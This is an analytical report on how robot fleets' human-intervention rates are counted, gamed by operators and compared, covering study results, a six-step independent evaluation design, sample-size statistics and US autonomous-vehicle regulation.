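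*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three rules for when a person should step in, using both real hardware and simulation. Under the paper's own rule, the robot requests a takeover only if none of the actions it is considering would do what the user wants. Under the second, a person watches and steps in at will. Under the third, the robot asks for help when several versions of its control software disagree. The table gives the average share of steps with human intervention.

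| Rule | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot finds no suitable action | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Person watches and decides | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Versions of the software disagree | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The rule alone can change the rate by a factor of five. The results also suggest that a simple correction would not make a company's figures comparable after it changes its rule, as Woowa did when its operators stopped watching every robot. Having a person watch raised the rate by a fifth in the block task but more than tripled it in the simulated one. Yuan and colleagues counted a clarifying question as one step of intervention, because answering is easier than taking over. In a run of 200 steps, a question would add 0.5 percentage points to the rate and a 30-step takeover would add 15, whereas counting events would give both the same weight.

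The person helping can also affect the intervention rate. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot estimates how likely its human partner is to help and divides the work accordingly. After two consecutive refusals, its estimate dropped to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. Such a robot would have a higher intervention rate with a more willing partner. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to ask only when help is likely to be useful, and treats the operator's expertise as a hidden factor. The same robot might then ask more often on a shift with experienced staff.

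*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that intervention figures are highly sensitive to calibration and to the choice of threshold. It recommends publishing them with a specification of the system that detects uncertainty and the data used to calibrate it. The company figures in the first table came with neither.

### When a low count earns a reward

The example of the two robots supports Koopman's warning about pressure to reduce requests. If each request costs $0.50 and each error $100, the cautious robot costs $250 in requests and $1,000 in errors, a total of $1,250. The bold one costs $25 in requests and $7,000 in errors, a total of $7,025. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer interventions would still choose the bold setting, and the published figure would immediately improve tenfold.

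The company may prefer the bold setting if other people bear most of the harm. If an error costs the company only $2 because delayed drivers or customers who refold their own shirts bear the rest, the cautious robot costs it $270 and the bold one $165. A regulator that published a ranking by intervention rate would then strengthen the company's existing incentive to choose the bold setting.

Engineers have other ways to lower a count without making the robot more capable:

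- The robot can wait longer before it asks, so that more problems clear up or a passer-by deals with them.
- The company can stop counting confirmations.
- Dispatchers can keep the robots away from difficult streets, and a laundry service can refuse pillowcases.
- Operators can hold back when they see a robot hesitate, as California's safety drivers had reason to do.

Some of these changes are sensible. A robot that waits three seconds for a lorry to move may not need to ask an operator for help, and avoiding a dangerous junction may be the right decision. But the published rate falls by the same amount whether a change removes a needless request for help or a useful check.

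None of the cases in the first table includes direct evidence that a company made its robots less cautious to improve its figure, but outsiders could not detect such a change from the figure.

Rewarding only a low error rate, on the other hand, favours robots that ask for help too often. A robot that asked about all 10,000 decisions would make no errors of its own, but a person would be making every decision. Frequent requests can also overwhelm the helpers, as they did at Waymo during the power cut. A sensible target therefore has to include errors, requests and the time people spend waiting.

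### Trends within one fleet

The best defence of intervention figures is that companies mostly don't need them for ranking. An operator needs them to decide how many people to put on the next shift, and leaving out unnecessary requests would make that number too low, because staff have to answer those too. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the cautious robot's 500 requests take 2.8 hours of staff time and the bold robot's 50 take 17 minutes.

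A company can also compare its fleet with its own past. This removes many of the differences between services, and it can show whether last month's software helped. The comparison works if four things stay the same:

- what the company counts, and what it divides by
- the mix of streets, hours, weather and items
- who may start an intervention, and what the helper may do
- the share of decisions that go wrong without a request

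The last condition is the one that companies are least likely to report, and without it a falling rate could simply mean bolder robots.

A change of route can reverse a trend. Suppose that a fleet needs help once per 100 km on quiet streets and ten times per 100 km on busy ones, and drives half its distance on each. Its overall rate is 5.5 per 100 km. A year later the robots have become worse everywhere, with 1.2 and 12 interventions per 100 km, but they now do 80% of their driving on quiet streets:

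0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4 per 100 km

The company can announce a fall of almost 40%. Publishing separate rates for quiet and busy streets would expose the decline.

A software update can change how cautious a robot is even when its doubt threshold stays the same. Liu and colleagues let their robot store the expert's corrections and use them later. Each addition changed the robot's doubt scores as well as its actions, so a threshold that had met the success target before an update might not meet it afterwards. The researchers had to recalibrate after every round, and a company that updates its software every week would have to do the same.

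A new staffing rule can change the intervention rate overnight, as the three rules in Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggest. Baemin's interventions per delivery fell to one-eighth of their initial level, but over the same period the service changed its staffing rules, introduced a new robot model and expanded its delivery area. It also extended its hours. Cho reported that at launch the robots worked on weekdays from 2 pm to 9 pm, or 35 hours a week, and they now work up to 98. Woowa would need separate figures from before and after each change to show how much of the fall came from the robots.

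Liu and colleagues' study of a simulated robot shows a more convincing trend. As the robot stored more corrections, it asked for help less often and completed more tasks. The researchers used the same test tasks after every round and kept the target success rate fixed, so easier tasks or a setting that made the robot ask for help less readily can't explain the improvement.

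## What an independent evaluation would require

To compare robots fairly, someone other than the company has to set the task, limit what human helpers may do, and count errors alongside requests for help. The six steps below show how a consumer organisation could do this for two home laundry robots. They would also work for robotaxis, delivery robots and warehouse robots, with different tasks and units.

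### 1. Fix the task, the conditions and what counts as success

The organisation writes its definitions before the first trial. One task is folding a whole household load as it comes out of the dryer, including pillowcases and inside-out shirts. Any item a robot rejects counts as unfolded. The robots work in ordinary homes, with the existing lighting and internet connection. A load is a success if the robot folds every item within two hours, damages nothing, and satisfies a judge who doesn't know which robot did the folding.

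A good task definition can be short. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, includes the task of connecting the cables inside a PC. The robot succeeds if the computer then boots and works normally. In the review's food delivery task, the delivery must cover at least 500 metres and be at least half as fast as a human delivery.

The company also has to keep its robot's threshold for asking the same throughout, because changing it would trade requests for errors.

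### 2. Define each class of help

| Class | When it counts | What to time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help | The robot asks, even if it then withdraws the request | The wait for an answer or a withdrawal |
| Remote assistance | A distant person gives advice | From opening the request to sending the answer |
| Remote driving or control | A distant person moves the wheels or arms | From takeover to handing back |
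| On-site recovery | An employee goes to the robot | From the call until the robot resumes work |
| Outside help | A customer or passer-by frees the robot or finishes its work | The time that person spends |
| Watching | A person monitors the robot without acting | All the time spent watching |

One problem can produce several log entries. If a robot drops a shirt behind its table and requests help, a remote operator can't reach the shirt with the robot, and the customer has to retrieve it, the log will show one request, one period of remote control and one case of outside help. Giving all three entries the same case number lets readers count either problems or entries.

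The log should also include automatic resets, although they don't count as help.

### 3. Record success, harm, help and time together

Each task gets one row in the data, with its outcome, any harm, every act of help and all the times. Separate totals would hide how these go together. Here is an invented result for 1,000 loads:

| | No help | Some help |
|---|---|---|
| Load succeeded | 880 | 90 |
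| Load failed | 20 | 10 |

The company could advertise that 97% of loads succeeded, or that 90% received no help. Only 88% succeeded without help, and a customer would care most about that figure. In the 20 loads that failed and received no help, either nobody noticed the problem or nobody acted on it.

Rivière and Denain describe a run in which a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human interventions and a 99.4% success rate. About five napkins therefore failed without adding to the intervention count.

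An evaluator would need to count harms separately by severity, because a total that adds crooked sleeves to torn shirts, or late meals to blocked ambulances, is meaningless. It would also need to report more than average times. May Mobility's network delay, for example, averages 100 to 140 milliseconds but reaches 500 at worst, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. For waits, the evaluator could publish the median and the slowest 1%.

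### 4. Get complete logs and check them against video

The evaluator needs the robot's own log, a record of every command that remote staff sent, a record of recovery crew call-outs, and the staff rota, so that they can check each against the others. If the rota lists ten people on duty all night and the log records only two responses from remote staff, the evaluator should ask what the others were doing.

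Video can reveal help that is missing from the logs. The evaluator reviews randomly chosen hours of footage, not just the minutes around logged events, and notes every intervention. The evaluator needs recordings of the operators' screens as well as of the robot, because a robot that pauses and then continues looks the same whether or not an operator intervened.

In the invented day at the start of this report, the fleet had one answered request per 2 hours 40 minutes of work, so finding 20 would take about 53 hours of video. If 18 of those 20 are in the log, its estimated completeness is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Finding 200 requests, with 180 of them in the log, would narrow the range to about 85% to 94% but would take more than 500 hours of video.

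In homes, this check conflicts with privacy. The organisation could recruit only households that consent to recording, or send an observer who takes notes.

### 5. Choose the trials without the company

The organisation draws homes at random from a list of willing households and decides which loads to score. The company's engineers and remote staff should not know which loads are being scored. Otherwise the company could assign its best operators to those loads, or have them watch the robots more closely.

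Every assigned trial has to stay in the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that on RoboArena, a community-run service where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs, some teams often did not complete all their assigned evaluations.

Suppose a tester is assigned 1,000 loads and completes 900, nine of which fail. The published failure rate is 1%. If the tester gave up on the other 100 because they were going badly, and 20 of them would have failed, the true rate is 2.9%. The evaluator can't know how many of the missing loads would have failed, but can publish the limits, which are 0.9% if none would have and 10.9% if all would have.

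### 6. Publish exclusions and software versions

Some exclusions are reasonable, such as a load interrupted by a power cut in the home. The evaluator publishes each exclusion with its reason, and gives the results with and without the excluded loads. A reader who considers power cuts part of normal life can then use the figure that includes those loads.

An independent evaluation should list abandoned and repeated runs alongside completed ones. A robot that needs help once every eight hours on average, at random moments, has a 37% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without any. A company that films three shifts has a 75% chance of recording at least one without an intervention, and if it publishes only that one, the robot looks far better than it is.

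The report also has to identify the software on the robot and the operators' consoles, the threshold at which the robot asks for help, and the number of staff on duty. A version number and a digital fingerprint of the files are enough to show whether the software changed, without revealing the code.

### How much a run without interventions proves

As with the laundry garments earlier, if *n* independent tasks each have a chance *p* of an intervention, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

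(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 tasks without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000, it could be 0.1%.

For the first 50,000 packages in Figure's livestream, the formula gives:

3 ÷ 50,000 = 0.006%, or one intervention per 16,700 packages

This bound applies only to events that Figure would have counted as interventions, so it leaves out packages with the label on the wrong side, automatic resets, and repairs made to a robot away from the conveyor. Rivière and Denain reviewed an earlier one-hour video of Figure's package handling, for which the company claimed 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, 50,000 packages would include 2,500 errors. An evaluator could check the labels in a random sample of packages on video. If a sample of 3,000 had no errors, the overall error rate would probably be below 0.1%.

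The bound also assumes that the packages are independent, but they all came down one conveyor within 40 hours. If trouble tends to affect whole shifts, because of a worn gripper or an awkward delivery of parcels, the run is closer to five trials of eight hours each. Five clean shifts leave an upper bound of 45% per shift. (The shortcut of 3 ÷ *n* is too rough for such small numbers, so this uses the exact formula.)

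Evaluators should plan for some interventions. With one intervention, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with three it becomes 7.8. To show a rate below 0.1%, a robot therefore needs 3,000 tasks with no interventions, 4,700 with one, or 7,800 with three. A robot with a true rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would fail 78% of 3,000-task tests that allowed no interventions.

No such trial can measure rare, serious harm. A robotaxi would have to drive 300 million miles without causing a serious injury to show that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo's whole fleet would need 75 weeks to drive that far. An evaluator therefore has to use the working fleet's records to assess this kind of harm.

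### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose that one laundry robot needs help with 1% of loads and the other with 2%. The usual formula for the number of loads per robot is:

tasks per service = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If the robots are equally good, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference in either direction. If their rates really are 1% and 2%, it has an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the difference.

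Rarer events need far more tasks. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 tasks per service, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

These numbers assume independent loads, but loads from the same home share problems such as a dark laundry room. The intra-site correlation measures how alike the results within a site are. It is 0 if one load tells us nothing about the next in the same home, and 1 if all the loads in a home turn out the same way. The required number of tasks rises by this factor:

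factor = 1 + (tasks per site − 1) × correlation

With 50 loads per home and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so each robot needs about 8,000 loads instead of 2,300. Other ways to divide the work give these totals:

| Loads per home | Factor | Loads per robot | Homes per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 3,400 | 340 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 25,000 | 130 |

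Running more loads in each home soon adds little statistical power. At this correlation, an evaluator with fewer than about 116 homes per robot could not reach 80% power, no matter how many loads it ran in each home.

Testing both robots in the same homes, on similar laundry, can reduce these numbers. If a dark room causes equal trouble for both robots, it doesn't affect the difference between them. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the robots' weaknesses are, which the organisation could estimate from a small pilot.

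Clustering also reduces how much evidence large commercial totals provide. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. If each client supplied 20,000 towels and the within-client correlation was 0.05, the total would provide only as much evidence about how the robot would do for other clients as about 200 independent towels. Commercial towels are so uniform that the correlation may be much lower, but even at 0.005 the equivalent would be only about 2,000 towels.

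### What outside checks have covered

None of the existing outside checks includes all six steps. The closest to an audit of remote help is a review that Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, examined how Waymo trains its remote staff and how the programme works in practice, and watched operations during a multi-day visit. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its policies and practices follow the AVSC's best practice for remote assistance. The announcement gives no rates of requests, wrong answers or long waits.

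The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a training programme and follows it, but weak evidence about the results, partly because the AVSC standard it used treats remote assistance as not safety-critical. A company could comply fully and still have an assistant give a wrong answer about a school bus, as happened in Austin two months later. Auditors visiting on ordinary days also could not see how staff would cope with the San Francisco power cut, which came the month after the announcement.

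Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed how the company works with emergency services, in a review that included driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes a statement that closed-course tests confirmed the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Such tests can show that a car is able to do something, but not how often it fails to on the street. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

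Epoch AI's review covers many more kinds of robot. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks for reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning how well a robot copes with new places and objects. They gave each task one of five ratings:

| Rating | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | 2 | Cooking, furniture assembly |
| Significant limits in the lab | 5 | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
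| Validated in the lab | 3 | Folding laundry, sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | 2 | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | 2 | Picking warehouse items |

The review asks the same questions about every robot and does not assume transfer unless someone has demonstrated it. But Rivière and Denain relied on demonstrations, published figures and interviews rather than their own trials. From interviews with roboticists, they estimated the reliability of warehouse robots such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch at "over 99%, possibly 99.9%", but a robot at 99% fails ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

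For underwater robots, they inferred reliability well above 99% from several years of commercial use. Long use shows that customers find a robot worth paying for, but not how much human help it gets. In a counterexample from their own review, Loki Robotics said that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but that many unusual cases required teleoperation.

Research laboratories come closer to controlled trials. Rivière and Denain cite a 2025 Toyota Research Institute study of "large behavior models". The study compared a model trained on broad data and then adapted to each task with models trained for only one task. The institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks. Even if all 1,800 real trials had been on a single task, with 900 for each kind of model, they would have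 been too few to tell a 1% failure rate from 2%. There were enough simulated trials to do so, but they can reveal only problems that the simulation includes.

RoboArena needs fewer trials because it ranks programs instead of measuring their failure rates. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that tournaments reduce the number of expensive tests, and that tasks from many contributors make it harder to tune a program to the benchmark. Programs receive Elo ratings, as in chess. A program with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, whether both programs are excellent or both are poor, so a buyer could not use the ratings to work out how often either one needs help.

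Another approach is to let an outsider set the tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a challenge that includes turning a key and spreading peanut butter says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without a sense of touch. According to the headline, robots beat the test in months, but Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average reliability on these tasks at around 52%. A challenge therefore has to state whether it rewards completing a task once or completing it reliably.

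Of the 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues' test of a simulated robot arm comes closest to the procedure described here, because they reported help and success together and repeated the same tasks after each round of learning. A commercial evaluation would have to add human helpers, real homes or streets, and an evaluator who did not build the robot.

### Access without publishing the logs

To protect trade secrets, an auditor or regulator could hold the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a short table covering the whole fleet: the number of tasks, the rate of each type of help per task, errors by severity, and waiting times. Locations, causes and hourly volumes would stay private. The company could correct factual mistakes before publication but not block the results. Delaying publication by a few months would make the table even less useful to rivals.

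If an evaluation is voluntary, the company can refuse it or limit what the auditor measures. Regulators can demand more. In its filing on the power cut, Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission a count of stopped cars that the company had at first called confidential. Laundry and warehouse robots have no comparable regulator, but a large customer could require access to the logs in its contract.

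Federal law does not yet provide this access for remote assistance. Several proposals would require data on automated vehicles, but most of them concern other events:

- Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act would cover injuries as well as miles and stoppages, but the summary by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) does not include remote assistance. Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced a House version in July 2025.
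- The SELF DRIVE Act, from Representative Bob Latta, would create a national repository of safety data. Gallagher (2026), in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, reports that companies would have to submit certain crashes and, every quarter, their miles in commercial service.
- Markey promised a separate bill on remote assistance in March 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said that it would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and network delay, along with "robust reporting requirements".

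The remote assistance bill is the most relevant of the three, but its status is unclear. Markey's office said in March that he would introduce it "soon". Five months later, FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* recounted his investigation without mentioning a bill, which is only weak evidence that he had not introduced one.

The SELF DRIVE Act could also weaken state oversight. Smart Cities Dive reported that draft language would stop states from regulating automated vehicles whose makers have a safety case on file with NHTSA, although it might allow rules for vehicles already in use. A safety case is a company's argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. If the final wording also blocked state reporting rules such as California's, the public could lose data on stuck cars before a federal replacement existed.

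Members will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not become law by the time the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Gallagher reports that Congress might fold the SELF DRIVE Act into a highway bill, but Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reports that the House never held a full vote on its highway bill and that the next Congress is expected to negotiate a long-term one.

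### The planned federal performance standard

On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. The strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026), but it lists a planned rulemaking on minimum performance standards for automated driving. The department also promises new voluntary guidance that should cover remote operations and over-the-air software updates.

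According to the federal regulatory agenda, NHTSA would use the rulemaking to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. It expects to identify the abilities that a vehicle needs, test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and choose measures to predict and track safety outcomes. The agenda gave October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, a request for comment that comes before any proposed rule. On 5 November, Legal 500 still described the notice as forthcoming.

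NHTSA is also spending $5 million on a three-year partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data and develop the standard (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026), so a finished version may be years away.

The planned tests could still fail to measure human intervention. If a car stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out, asks a remote assistant for help and then crosses correctly, NHTSA would have to decide whether it has passed. A car might pass every test with help that would not be available during a citywide power cut. The test rules should therefore state which help the car may use, how long it may wait and what happens if nobody answers. The agenda would allow such rules, since NHTSA intends the tests to address cases where the automated system would be the "sole driver".

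### The cost

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robot tests need either large simulations or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. The laundry comparison would be expensive. If each service is tested in 160 homes that do four loads a week, 50 loads per home take 12.5 weeks. Three months' rent at Isaac 0's price of $450 a month would cost $216,000 per service. Paying a reviewer $30 an hour to spend five minutes on each of a service's 8,000 loads would add $20,000.

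A less precise test would cost much less. Distinguishing a 5% intervention rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 independent loads per robot, or 630 with ten loads in each of 63 homes. One month's rent would be about $28,000. This test would be enough to warn buyers about a robot that needs twice as much help as its rival, provided that both need help fairly often.

For a large fleet already in service, collecting the tasks costs almost nothing. Eight thousand trips are 2% of what Waymo completes in a week, so most of the expense is reviewing them. To support a claim that fewer than one remote answer in 10,000 is wrong, an auditor would need to review 30,000 answers and find no errors. At a minute each, this would take 500 hours and cost $15,000 at $30 an hour. That is a small expense for a company with hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week but could be a heavy one for a startup with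 20 robots, so a regulator could require the full evaluation only above a certain fleet size.

### Tests that go out of date

Weave updates its robots every week, so a 12.5-week evaluation would cover about a dozen software versions. The company could freeze the software for the test, except for urgent safety fixes. If it kept updating, the result would be an average over the period and may not describe any single version well. That average would still be useful to a customer who will receive the weekly updates too.

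Between full evaluations, a smaller test can catch a bad update. For example, if a robot normally fails 1% of tasks, the evaluator could run 200 independent tasks after each update and raise an alarm if six or more fail.

| True failure rate after the update | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 2% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% |

The small test would almost always detect an update that broke something badly but would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate. Several slightly worse updates in a row could pass unnoticed, so the evaluator should also add up the results over many weeks.

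If the 200 tasks never changed, the company could tune its robot to them. The evaluator should draw them each time from a larger hidden pool with the same mix of easy and difficult tasks. A full evaluation should follow any alarm, and any change to the threshold at which the robot asks for help, what the helpers are allowed to do, or the kinds of work the robot accepts.
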